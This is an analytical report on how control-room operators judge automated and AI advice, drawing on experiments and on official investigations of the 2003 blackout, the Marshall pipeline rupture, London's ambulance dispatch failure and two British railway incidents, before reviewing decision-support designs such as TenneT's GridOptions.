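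*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a result from outside the control room, based on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. One form of help, which showed people the model's output, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. On the questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not.

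This is weaker evidence of severe automation bias than it seems, because accuracy on those questions was no lower than without help. Many of the people who adopted a wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway. Averaged over all 122 questions, the help raised accuracy by about 10 points, although the model was right on only 38% of them, far below the supposed 70% threshold. The result may not carry over to a control room, because these people were only answering questions, while a controller can't always recover a minute lost to bad advice.

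The rate at which people accept wrong advice therefore overstates how often it misleads them. Among the pilots, four of the ten who received an automatic proposal chose the bad eastern route, but so did one of the ten who had only their own sketches.

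## What went wrong in documented control-room failures?

In a working control room, a mistaken belief can persist for hours, through a change of shift and despite telephone calls from people who know better. Experiments don't show this because they end once the participants have made their choices, but official investigators have reconstructed several such cases in detail. The five below come from a power grid, two railway signalling centres, an oil pipeline and an ambulance service. All involved conventional software, so they are only indirect evidence about machine-learned advice.

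### Alarms that stopped without notice

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from Ohio across the northeastern United States and Ontario. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, traces it to the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. Its operators relied on a conventional energy management system to alert them when a line disconnected or a measurement passed its limit. At 14:14 the alarm program got stuck while processing one event and new events piled up behind it, but the system had no alarm to warn operators that the program had failed.

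| Time | On the grid or in the computers | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | Alarms stop arriving |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm. A neighbouring utility calls at 14:32, but the operator has seen nothing |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup | Automatic messages reach the computer staff, who do not tell the operators |
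| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarm program is still frozen | Computer staff believe they have fixed the fault and do not check with the operators |
| 15:19 | | The neighbour calls again. The operator replies that there have been no alarms, so there is no problem |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm. Power stations and other control centres start calling |
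| 15:41 | Star–South Canton disconnects for good | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:05 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects and the blackout begins to spread | Operators know the grid is in trouble but have not cut off any customers to relieve it |

The three lines were lost because they touched overgrown trees, not because the alarms failed. All three were carrying less than their emergency limits. With working alarms, FirstEnergy's operators would have known which lines they had already lost. They still might not have known what losing another line would do, because the company did not routinely run contingency analysis.

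After the alarms failed, the rest of FirstEnergy's system went on collecting correct measurements and passing them to neighbouring control centres, so outsiders knew more about FirstEnergy's lines than its own operators did. The operators could have seen the open lines by paging through the individual displays, but they had no reason to look. One operator's log mentions a loss of alarms at 14:14, though the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote the entry then or later.

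The operators also treated the alarms' silence as evidence against the people calling them. That is reasonable for a single call but not for several. As an invented example, suppose an operator thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the alarms have failed, and one in 20 that a caller is mistaken. After one call, a mistaken caller is about 50 times as likely as failed alarms. After two independent calls about different lines, two mistaken callers are less than three times as likely as failed alarms. After three, failed alarms are about eight times as likely as three mistaken callers, but an operator who hears only one of the calls would still dismiss it.

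In Ohio the calls went to different people. The task force found that operators rarely passed on what they had heard, and called this the most critical factor in the delay. One operator sat across the hall from the others, and each kept a separate handwritten log. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the North American grid reliability body, is harsher on the operators and calls them "complicit" for not noticing that alarms had stopped. The operators did miss a lot, but the computer staff had known since 14:54 that both servers were down, and one conversation with them would have told the operators why the alarms had stopped.

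### A state estimator left switched off

A second control room, at FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, MISO, should have caught the problem. Its state estimator and contingency analysis were conventional tools still under development. At about 12:15 the estimator gave a poor result because its model included a line that was out of service. An analyst stopped the estimator from running automatically every five minutes, corrected the model, and got a good result soon after 13:00. The analyst then went to lunch, having forgotten to turn the automatic runs back on.

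Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but by then another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had failed in a neighbouring area, and the model did not reflect that outage either. At 15:09 an engineer identified this line as the likely cause. A MISO operator replied, wrongly, that it was in service. Twenty minutes passed before anyone telephoned the neighbouring coordinator to check. Full automatic operation resumed at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

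The Stuart–Atlanta line had almost no effect on FirstEnergy's grid and mattered only because the wrong entry stopped the estimator from reaching an answer. With a working estimator, MISO could have learned soon after 15:05 that losing Hanna–Juniper would overload another line, up to 26 minutes before Hanna–Juniper was lost. This assumes that the model would have registered the loss of Harding–Chamberlin, which is doubtful because MISO's software had not yet been set up to recognise a line failure from open switches.

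The investigators concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 could have prevented the wider blackout. That is about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon. Operators are unlikely to disconnect so many customers while they still suspect the fault is on somebody else's grid.

### Speed limits that no train received

The operators in Ohio received no information. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes a case in Wales where signallers received false confirmation that all was well.

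The line has no signals beside the track. A computer running conventional software sends each train its permission to proceed and its speed limit, which the driver reads on a screen in the cab. In October 2017 seven temporary speed limits were in force, all meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. The computer lost these limits from its memory whenever it restarted, so a second conventional program, GEST, kept a copy and reloaded it.

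Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the computer restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. GEST had developed a fault, probably because of a corrupted database, and did not reload the limits. Before letting trains run again, signallers had to compare the limits on GEST's display with a printed list. The display showed every limit with a green flag, which was supposed to mean the computer had it. GEST also enabled the button for resuming service, which should have stayed locked if anything was missing. At about 23:19 the signallers resumed service.

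As far as the investigation shows, they did nothing wrong. The part of GEST that should have reloaded the limits also updated the display, so when it failed, the limits were missing and the display still showed data from before the restart.

The next morning, three trains crossed the affected stretch and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02 a fourth ran at 80 km/h where the temporary limit was 30 km/h. Its driver reported a fault with the information on the screen, and a technician then found that no train was receiving the temporary limits. Nobody was hurt. A person at a crossing who can see 200 metres along the track would have 24 seconds before a train at 30 km/h arrived, but only 9 seconds at 80 km/h.

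There were other clues that night. The flags would have come back all at once, whereas after a normal restart they disappear and return one by one, but signallers did not have to watch them return. An error message also appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally works, and neither the signallers' training nor the manual explained it. Drivers had a better source, a weekly notice of temporary limits that they have to read, but only the fourth driver raised the alarm.

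The designers had relied on the signallers' check to bring the system up to the highest of four safety levels. The check could do that only if the display was independent of the reloading process, but this was not a written requirement. The supplier had by then changed a related French system to keep temporary limits in permanent memory, which would have prevented the Cambrian failure. It did not make the same change in Wales because it considered the signallers' check sufficient, although the check could not detect this fault.

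RAIB recommended a technical solution so that signallers would no longer have to verify reloaded limits. That makes sense here, since more careful signallers would have seen the same green flags. Only a probable cause of GEST's fault is known, because staff deleted the database and lost the event logs while restoring service.

### Leak alarms explained away

When an oil pipeline ruptured at Marshall, Michigan, the software was right, but the controllers convinced themselves not to believe it. A pipeline is a different kind of network from a railway or power grid, but its controllers also depend on screens to know what is happening hundreds of miles away. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, follows the case through three shifts in Enbridge's control centre in Edmonton, Canada.

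The pipeline split open at 17:58 on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Within five minutes, conventional leak-detection software that tracked the balance of oil in the pipe raised the alarm for the largest kind of leak. The analyst responsible for interpreting the software attributed the alarm to column separation, a bubble of vapour that forms when the pipe is not completely full. The operators stopped worrying when the alarm cleared, but it had cleared only because the shutdown had stopped the flow, leaving no imbalance to measure.

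The night operator later said nobody had told him about the alarms. He restarted the pipeline at 04:04, and the first leak alarm appeared at 04:12. A company rule required a shutdown if column separation lasted more than 10 minutes. The shift lead and a second analyst told him to keep pumping. Another shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the pipe, and he estimated that time at 20 minutes. The operator pumped for 59 minutes. Towards the end, he was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons, less than 11 minutes' worth at that rate. He told a colleague that either the pipe had drained or "I'm leaking".

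At 06:35 the shift lead, the analyst and a supervisor discussed the problem by telephone. The analyst said the alarm was false because the software was unreliable during column separation, and that the missing oil was filling the pipe. The supervisor told them to try again. The second attempt lasted from 07:20 to 07:52, with more alarms and almost no pressure beyond the break. The operator said "Something about this feels wrong" just before his shift ended.

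In the morning another operator noticed the sudden pressure drop in the previous evening's records. A shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the pipeline. The manager didn't think so, partly because "We haven't had any phone calls", and approved a third start. Local people had been calling the emergency services about the smell since 21:25, but those calls never reached Edmonton. At 11:17 a gas company worker telephoned the control centre to report oil in a creek, and staff closed the valves a minute later. About 843,000 gallons had escaped, 81% of it pumped in during the two restarts.

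### When a reasonable doubt stops being reasonable

The first dismissal is easy to understand. A pipeline expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* said that 99 in 100 alarms from such systems are false, and this pipeline had experienced column separation three times in the previous 12 months.

But the staff could have tested this explanation, because pumping should have filled a pipe that was only part-empty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a part-empty pipe fills within the estimated time in 19 cases out of 20, and a broken one never does. A 1% chance of a leak then rises to 17% after one failed attempt. If a second attempt is an independent test and also fails, the chance rises to 80%. Even at 17%, sending someone to look would do far less harm than pumping more oil into a possible leak. The staff instead took the failed attempt as a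 sign that the bubble was unusually large. Their theory also gave them a reason to discount the alarm, so no further alarm could count against it.

The 10-minute rule required a shutdown whatever the cause, so this reasoning should have been unnecessary. The Tyee's *Marking 20 years* (2012) quotes the NTSB on the rule's origin. The company introduced it after a 1991 spill in which its controllers also blamed column separation and a faulty instrument, and pumped oil into a broken pipeline for more than an hour. In 2010 its staff again decided they knew the cause and set aside the rule, which was meant to guard against such mistaken diagnoses.

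The NTSB blamed "inadequate training of control center personnel", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB*. Training might have helped, but years of experience did not. The operator on duty when the pipe broke had 29 years of experience, though he was requalifying after a long absence. The night operator who suspected a leak had about three and a half years, but he had also seen much more evidence, so this does not show that novices are better judges. He lacked support from his superiors for acting on his suspicion.

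### London's ambulances without paper

The London Ambulance Service case shows what can happen when managers take away controllers' means of correcting the software. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes a conventional computer system that took emergency calls, tracked ambulances and proposed which one to send. For some months staff had used it alongside paper copies. Allocators, who chose the ambulance, worked closely with radio operators in three regional teams. They corrected ambulance positions by hand and overrode proposals that made no sense.

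At 07:00 on 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service stopped using paper. Staff could now send only the ambulances that the computer proposed. Allocators moved to unfamiliar places in the control room, away from the radio operators, and now covered all of London. Some call-takers could send an ambulance themselves if the nearest was less than 11 minutes away. The software was the same as in previous weeks, so the new working arrangements are the most likely cause of what followed. They all began at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

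The system needed nearly perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free, but radio messages failed in some parts of the city, crews under pressure missed a button or pressed the wrong one, and some took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Staff could cope in the quiet early hours of the shift. As calls increased, the computer lost track of more ambulances and sent two to the same incident, or sent a distant ambulance when another was closer. Each unexplained status produced a message for staff to deal with. These messages piled up, slowed the system and scrolled off the screen, while patients rang again to ask where their ambulance was.

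Such a system can seem stable and then collapse. In an invented example, one job in ten leaves an ambulance with the wrong status, and staff can correct eight errors an hour. They keep up at 60 jobs an hour, which produce six errors, but at 100 jobs there are ten errors and two go uncorrected each hour. The uncorrected errors cause bad allocations and repeat calls, which take up the time staff had for corrections. Soon staff can correct only six errors an hour, and the backlog grows faster.

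The inquiry found that the service carried fewer patients than its October average on both days, although managers had blamed unusually high demand. Much of the extra telephone traffic came from repeat and duplicate calls. On the first day the average time to answer a call peaked at around 10 minutes.

After managers told staff to use voice radio as little as possible, the number of orders successfully sent to ambulances by data link went up. But with so little talking, nobody corrected the wrong orders. A manager watching that figure would have seen an improvement while the service was getting worse. At one point staff also cleared the queue of error messages to speed up the computer, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance.

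On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to paper copies and local discretion, which worked reasonably well for a week. Then, shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the system crashed because a programmer had left in code that gradually used up the server's memory. The backup, which nobody had tested properly, did not take over. Staff switched to pencil and paper, and there was little disruption because the night was quiet. The crash therefore did less damage than the days when, in the inquiry's judgement, the computer had worked as its designers intended.

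The media linked patients' deaths to the October breakdown, but the inquiry stated that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death. This does not rule out harm, since a coroner needs evidence about an individual patient, but it is a reason not to repeat the death tolls sometimes given for this case.

According to the inquiry, the original concept depended on everyone having complete confidence in the system, and regular second-guessing would have made it work less well. This is partly true, because if an allocator sends a different ambulance and the change isn't entered in the computer, its next proposal will be worse. But only crews and allocators could tell when the computer's information was wrong. The service needed to give them a quick way to enter corrections, but instead it made corrections harder.

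### A level crossing that stayed red

In the last case, the equipment was working. On 24 January 2013 a train travelling at almost 100 miles an hour killed a cyclist on a level crossing at Witham, in Essex, while the crossing's lights were red and its alarm was sounding. He had used the crossing regularly for about six years. RAIB's *Fatal accident at Motts Lane level crossing* (2014) suggests that he may have been used to seeing red lights long before a train arrived, and so judged for himself whether it was safe to cross.

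The crossing is 700 metres beyond Witham station. If it closed as soon as a stopping train approached the station, people would have to wait at the crossing while passengers got on and off, so the interlocking had a 75-second delay. The train stood at a red signal in the platform while the crossing stayed open, and the crossing closed shortly before the train was due to leave.

Automatic Route Setting (ARS) stopped this arrangement from working. Its designer also wanted to avoid long closures, so ARS waited until a stopping train had reached the platform before setting the route ahead. Apparently the designer did not realise that the interlocking already had a delay, or that the delay worked only if the route was set before the train arrived. As a result, the crossing closed as soon as the train reached the platform.

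Some signallers made the closures longer still by using the "non-stopping" setting for every train, although they had a separate setting for trains that stopped at Witham.

| Type of train and how its route was set | Time the crossing was closed before the train arrived |
|---|---|
| Non-stopping train at full speed | About 40 seconds |
| Stopping train, signaller sets the route early | 44 seconds |
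| Stopping train, ARS sets the route | At least 1 minute 30 seconds |
| Stopping train, "non-stopping" setting | At least 3 minutes 30 seconds |

The signallers had sensible reasons for using the "non-stopping" setting. It gave late trains a clearer run into the station and avoided sending trains towards a red signal that a driver might pass by mistake. RAIB found no evidence that anyone had trained the signallers in the use of the settings since 1996. The crossing had no public telephone, so people waiting there could not ask what was going on, and to the signallers in the London control room the workaround appeared to have only benefits.

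The crossing was probably closed about 41% of the time in the busiest hours. Even a person with a bicycle or pushchair needed only 11.5 seconds to cross. After the accident, when signallers had started using the correct settings, investigators watched 56 people use the crossing during one evening peak. Seven crossed on red, all during one closure of 4 minutes 39 seconds.

ARS and the workaround were at most an indirect cause of the cyclist's death. The train that hit him was not due to stop at Witham, and the lights had turned red about 45 seconds before it arrived, as intended. Neither ARS nor the workaround lengthened that warning. If they contributed, it was because he had learned from them over the years that a red light did not mean a train was close. Nobody can know what he was thinking, and in the dark he may not have picked out the train's headlight among the station lights.

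Network Rail (2016), which owns the railway, acknowledged in a safety briefing that the automatic and manual controls "differed and conflicted". The regulator, ORR (2017), attributed the problem to poor integration between the signalling control systems and the interlocking. Both are right about the software, but the signallers' own override caused the longest closures, and the signallers could not see the people affected.

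### Different failures need different checks

The cases differ in what the controllers could have noticed.

| Type of failure | Case | What controllers had to go on | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent loss | Ohio | No alarms | Nearly 90 minutes | Calls from neighbours and power stations |
| False picture | Cambrian line | Green flags for limits that no train received | About 11 hours | A train driver |
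| True warning dismissed | Marshall | Repeated leak alarms | Over 17 hours | A gas company worker |
| Allocation from bad data | London | Wrong ambulance positions and growing queues | More than a day | Late ambulances and repeat calls |
| Conflicting rules and a workaround | Witham | Trains running normally | Up to 16 years | The investigation of a death |

More attentive controllers would have helped most in Ohio, where correct readings were a few screens away. They would have helped less on the Cambrian line, because the display they were watching was false. The Marshall controllers had paid attention to the alarms and discussed them at length, but they needed a rule requiring them to stop the pumps. In London, staff could see that things were going wrong but no longer had the means to fix them. At Witham, someone would have had to measure how long people waited at the crossing, which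 was not part of a signaller's job.

In the first three cases, the decisive information came from people outside the control room, some of whom were looking at the equipment or the oil. Such reports are valuable because they do not depend on the control room's software. But operators can easily dismiss them, as they did in Ohio, or may never receive them, as happened with the emergency calls in Michigan.

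These cases don't show how often such failures happen, because investigators study the occasions that ended badly or nearly did. If the Cambrian computer had restarted 10 to 12 times a year since the system opened in 2011, signallers would have made the same check more than 60 times, but investigators looked closely at only one of those checks. Enbridge's controllers had blamed column separation before and presumably been right. Their reasoning looks worse to a reader who already knows the pipe had broken than it would have at 18:05 that evening.

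### What carries over to AI advice

The failures in Ohio and Wales did not depend on how the software reached its answers. A neural network also needs current data and runs on servers that can stall. If it were given the speed limits from before the restart, it would produce advice that looked sensible but was wrong. If a language model recommends an action and then describes the evidence for it, a controller who finds the description convincing has not checked the advice independently, because the description, like the green flags in the Cambrian case, comes from the same source as the possible error.

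At Marshall, the worst advice came from human analysts, whose job was to tell operators what the leak software's alarms meant. They gave the operators a plausible reason to ignore the alarms. An AI assistant that interprets alarms would have the same role and could make the same mistake. It might do better if it compared the volumes pumped and received and kept track of failed explanations across shifts. But an assistant trained on past alarms, nearly all of them false, could also learn to explain away the rare true one.

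London's problem would affect an optimiser or a learned policy as much as it affected the 1992 software, because neither can choose the nearest free ambulance without knowing where the ambulances are. Simulators can hide this weakness if, like the one Castagna and colleagues used, they assume perfect communication. A test of a dispatch tool would need to include lost messages and crews who press the wrong button, and let the errors build up over a whole shift.

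A trained policy could repeat the Witham failure in two ways. If its simulator left out the 75-second delay, it could learn the same bad timing as ARS. If it was trained to imitate signallers, it could learn the "non-stopping" habit and apply it to every train, including those handled by signallers who had never used it. Either could happen without a malfunction and while trains were running well.

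Faults like these would probably be harder to trace and repair in a learned system. Investigators at Witham found the rule that caused the long closures and could say what should replace it. After the Cambrian failure, engineers built a replica of the system and reproduced the fault. Engineers could also rerun a learned policy if someone had saved its exact version and inputs, but they might find no single rule to correct.

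None of these cases involved software that recommended a wrong action in an unfamiliar situation and gave persuasive reasons for it. London's system came closest, but its proposals were wrong mainly because its data was wrong, and the staff already distrusted it. The flight-planning experiments are still better evidence than any of these accidents for how controllers respond to confident, well-argued but mistaken advice.

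## Which designs help controllers judge advice?

The pilots who chose the bad eastern route had treated the software's proposal as the default. Designers can try to prevent this by, for example, showing more than one plan, having the tool warn when its confidence is low, or asking for the controller's own plan first. Researchers have tested most of these designs on members of the public or in simulations without a human operator. The fullest account from a working control room is of GridOptions, the switching planner used by the Dutch transmission system operator TenneT.

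### Several plans instead of one answer

GridOptions follows an idea called evaluative AI, which the computer scientist Tim Miller set out in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Software designed this way filters out unlikely options and gives evidence for and against whichever option the person wants to examine, but it does not have to recommend one.

TenneT built the tool for part of its 110-kilovolt grid, where new solar parks have changed the usual flows. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, one of whom works for TenneT, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a TSO's control room. The first version used conventional search and no machine learning. Operators use it to plan how nine substations should be arranged at every step of the next day.

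According to Viebahn and colleagues, the program finds these plans by first running a quick power-flow calculation for every permitted layout at every time step. A permitted layout has at most three open busbar couplers (the switches that join two busbars), and no single failure can cut off part of the grid. The program then keeps the layouts that stay within limits longest, while making sure there are several to choose from at every time of day.

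Next, the program links these layouts into plans for the whole day. It gives each change of layout a penalty based on line loads, the amount of switching and the complexity of the result, then looks for the sequence with the lowest total penalty. It repeats the search with many random weightings of these factors, so one plan may keep loads low while another needs hardly any switching. It also adds plans that keep a single layout all day.

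This produces far too many plans for anyone to read, and many are nearly the same. The program groups them by the substations they use and takes the best few from each group, which leaves 20 to 30. Without the grouping, an operator might have to choose among 20 versions of the same plan. Finally, the commercial software that operators already use for their own studies runs a full power-flow check on each plan.

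The operator sees a table with the highest load at each hour, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Hours that pass a warning threshold are marked in yellow or red. In one example, the default plan, which keeps every coupler closed, would have broken the N-1 rule for much of the day. Switching two substations in the morning removed all but one of the overloads. Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

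TenneT's first control-room version tested a fixed shortlist of plans against the next day's forecast, instead of calculating new plans every evening. Daily calculation took too long, and operators would have had to understand an unfamiliar set of plans each day before they could safely use one. Analysts would update the shortlist about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. A shortlist will miss some plans that suit one unusual day, but operators get to know the plans on it and so should check them faster.

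### What eight operators did with GridOptions

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied all eight senior operators who used the tool. Each had a session alone in the control room, answered questions about trust in AI, and worked through 11 small tasks. Three later carried out broader tasks however they liked, while the researchers recorded what they did.

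The recordings show a 20-step path from problem to plan. The operator chooses the day and the data, looks at the default plan, finds the congested hours, and opens a table to see which lines are overloaded and by how much. If the default plan is inadequate, the operator adds the alternative plans to the overview, picks the most promising, and checks its line loads in the same way. In the last two steps, the operator opens a drawing of the substation and reads off the switches to change. Operators sometimes skipped these two steps because they already knew the switching, probably a benefit of the shortlist.

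| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the 11 tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the path the designers expected | 100 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings, and the other two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. This is good evidence that operators can navigate the tool.

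The usability and workload scores are much weaker evidence. They come from three people, two of whom the researchers picked because they had done best in the first session. The operators also worked through prepared tasks one at a time, so a workload score of zero is little evidence of how they would cope on a busy evening.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that no task contained poor advice, so the study does not show whether operators would catch it. The perfect match with the expected path does not show this either, because none of the 20 steps takes the operator to a source outside the tool. If the forecast left out a line closed for maintenance, the default plan and all the alternatives would share the error, and comparing them would not reveal it. A choice of plans gives more protection against a wrong objective, because an operator who cares about something the ranking ignores can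 pick another plan.

### Does evidence for and against help?

Two experiments tested the general idea on members of the public and produced different results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. A simple machine-learning model made predictions, half of them wrong by design. One group saw the prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels.

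The evidence was a weight for each feature of the house. The weight is the logarithm of how many times more likely the feature is in, for example, an expensive house than in other houses. In that case, a positive weight is evidence that the house is expensive, and a negative weight is evidence that it is not.

| What people saw | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a right one |
|---|---|---|
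| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Its evidence only | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% |

Showing evidence on every option therefore made people about 21 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice and about 7 points more likely to reject right advice, without slowing them down. If both mistakes are equally harmful, this design reduces overall harm only when more than about 24% of the advice is wrong. If following wrong advice is 20 times as harmful, as in the earlier railway example, the threshold falls to about 1.6%. Both thresholds are somewhat too low, because they assume that everyone who avoided the wrong price found the right one.

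People still made mistakes when the evidence was misleading. For one house, every weight pointed to the medium price range, so everyone chose that range, but the actual price was in the high range.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from letting people call up evidence for and against. In this experiment, 375 people estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Those who could call up this evidence did worst on average, and those who saw only a recommendation did best, but the differences were not statistically significant. The group with evidence took 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for the group with only a recommendation, and only 63% of the evidence group opened all of it every time.

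The model in that experiment was right in 15 of 20 cases, so participants had less wrong advice to resist than in the house-price test. They also had to press a button to see the evidence, whereas Le and colleagues displayed it automatically. A busy controller would probably press the button even less often, which is a reason to put the important comparison on the main screen, as GridOptions does with its hourly loads.

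### Tools that warn when they may fail

A tool could focus controllers' limited checking time by flagging its own doubtful advice. The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions have tested such flagging with learned, rule-based and mixed programs that run a simulated grid.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version. A program could send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid, but each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget" that represented a human operator's patience. The budget held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day.

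An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. The ideal was 35 minutes, which the researchers considered enough for an operator to study the problem. The published scores fit the formula

100 × (1 − ((35 − t)/25)²),

where t is the number of minutes' warning. (The paper prints it without the square.) An alarm 20 minutes ahead scored 64, or 43 if it named the wrong area. A blackout without a valid alarm cost 200 points, and a week with no blackout earned 100. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

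The two best programs each kept the power on in 16 of 24 simulated weeks. The winner gave valid alarms for five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up for four of its eight. Most of the other alarms came only 10 minutes before the blackout, often just after the simulated attacker had disconnected an important line. The scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area.

The winning program sent 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over the whole test, including those five valid warnings. Some of the others may have flagged real dangers that the program then avoided, but an operator would still have had to investigate about 16 alarms for each valid warning of a blackout. Marot and colleagues conclude that such programs are not yet trustworthy enough.

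They also found that valid warnings were harder to give for a more capable program. A simple rule sounded an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. When the program it monitored did nothing, the rule gave valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios, since an overloaded grid predictably fails if nobody intervenes. When the program took skilled corrective action, the rule gave valid warning in 10. A more elaborate rule, which also simulated the loss of each line that the attacker might target, raised these figures to 21 and 13.

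In the 2023 competition, the warnings were about something slightly different, whether the program could cope if a line failed within the next hour. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), by the winning company, Artelys, gives the top three warning scores as 61, 49 and 47. The runner-up ran the grid slightly better than the winner and lost mainly because of its warnings. The paper doesn't report what share of the warnings were right.

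How often such a program sends an alert depends on what its designers reward. *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, from the French grid operator RTE, sets default rewards of −10 for a blackout without an alert, +2 for a blackout with one, −1 for a needless alert and +1 for correctly sending no alert. If p is the chance of a blackout, sending an alert scores higher on average when 2p − (1 − p) is greater than −10p + (1 − p), which is when p exceeds one in seven. If a program learned this perfectly, its alerts near that threshold would be needless about six times out of seven. That may be sensible when the risk is a blackout, but controllers should know about it, or they will mistake the needless alerts for a fault.

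No human operators took part in either competition, so nobody knows whether 35 minutes is enough or whether people would keep responding. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) proposes a way to avoid a late handover to a person. Its learned controller for local grids passes control to a fallback program when conditions look unfamiliar. This helps only if the fallback is safe in those conditions.

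### Drawing the limits of safe action

Another kind of display shows which actions are safe, and the controller compares the software's proposal with them. Suppose an aircraft would come too close to another on any heading between 080 and 100 degrees. The display shades that range, and the software proposes 095. The controller can see that the proposal lies in the shaded area without repeating the calculation. The display also shows how much room is on either side, so a controller who wants a wider margin can choose 110.

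The heading diagrams in the MUFASA follow-up and MAHALO experiments worked this way. Neither experiment deliberately included dangerous advice, so they could not show whether a diagram would expose a dangerous turn.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of airline pilots. When software highlighted the constraints at nearby airports, pilots accepted its help more readily and over-relied on it less often than when it recommended an airport. Pilots decided faster when they had both the constraints and a recommendation. Choosing an airport is closer to a controller's work than pricing houses is, but it is still a different job.

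If the software has the other aircraft's speed wrong, it will shade the wrong headings, and its own bad proposal may fall outside the shaded area and appear safe. A display that calculated the limits from a separate radar feed would give more protection than one that used the adviser's own prediction. Some limits are also hard to draw. A heading has one dimension, whereas a switching plan for nine substations has many, which may be why GridOptions uses tables.

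### Explanations that make checking quicker

An explanation helps a controller judge advice if it makes an error easier to find. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research that similarly found that explanations prevent blind acceptance only when they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. In the earlier example of two trains and a missed bus, "240 passenger-minutes against 800, connections not counted" would let a dispatcher see in seconds what is missing. A fluent paragraph on why train A should go first might take longer to read and leave out the bus.

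Experiments outside control rooms give mixed results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a fact-checking study with 208 participants, people followed wrong AI advice 32% to 39% of the time, depending on the type of explanation. They found the source documents the most useful thing on the screen, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. A controller's equivalent would be the meter reading or driver's report behind the recommendation, preferably one click away.

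*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the effect of explanations depended on the task. In one set of puzzles, seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but adding an explanation only made them more confident. On questions from a law school admission test, people who saw explanations written by a language model agreed most often with right answers and recovered most often from wrong ones. This may be because readers can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, whereas an explanation of a visual pattern may give them less to check.

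Expertise gives some protection against wrong suggestions, though perhaps less when the suggestions come with reasons. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong label and no explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 76% of the public's. When it gave only written reasoning, the groups did not differ significantly. Control rooms should therefore not assume that experienced staff will notice when a well-written argument is wrong.

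More explanation may also lead controllers to reject sound advice, as in the MAHALO trials, where the explanation could reveal a safety margin they would not have chosen.

### Asking for the controller's plan first

If the controller decides before seeing the advice, the software's proposal can't become the default. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list a similar role for interfaces, called "animation", in which the software requires the person to reflect or contribute.

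Reicherts and colleagues tried a version with 21 people choosing investments. In one condition, a language model recommended funds. In the other, people first wrote down what they intended to do and why, and the model commented on what they wrote. The second method led to slightly better decisions and fitted people's own thinking better, but it took more effort and produced fewer new ideas. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred.

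Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can make people too attached to their own answer. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who had already judged an X-ray used AI advice less, even though the AI was more accurate. This is partly why the MAHALO project recommended giving advice early.

The two findings suit different jobs. A grid operator planning tomorrow's switching has time to sketch a plan before opening GridOptions. A dispatcher with two minutes doesn't, but could click on the train that should go first before seeing the tool's choice. Even one click per decision would be too much for 60 routine decisions an hour, so the tool could require it only when a mistake would be serious, and in a few other cases chosen at random.

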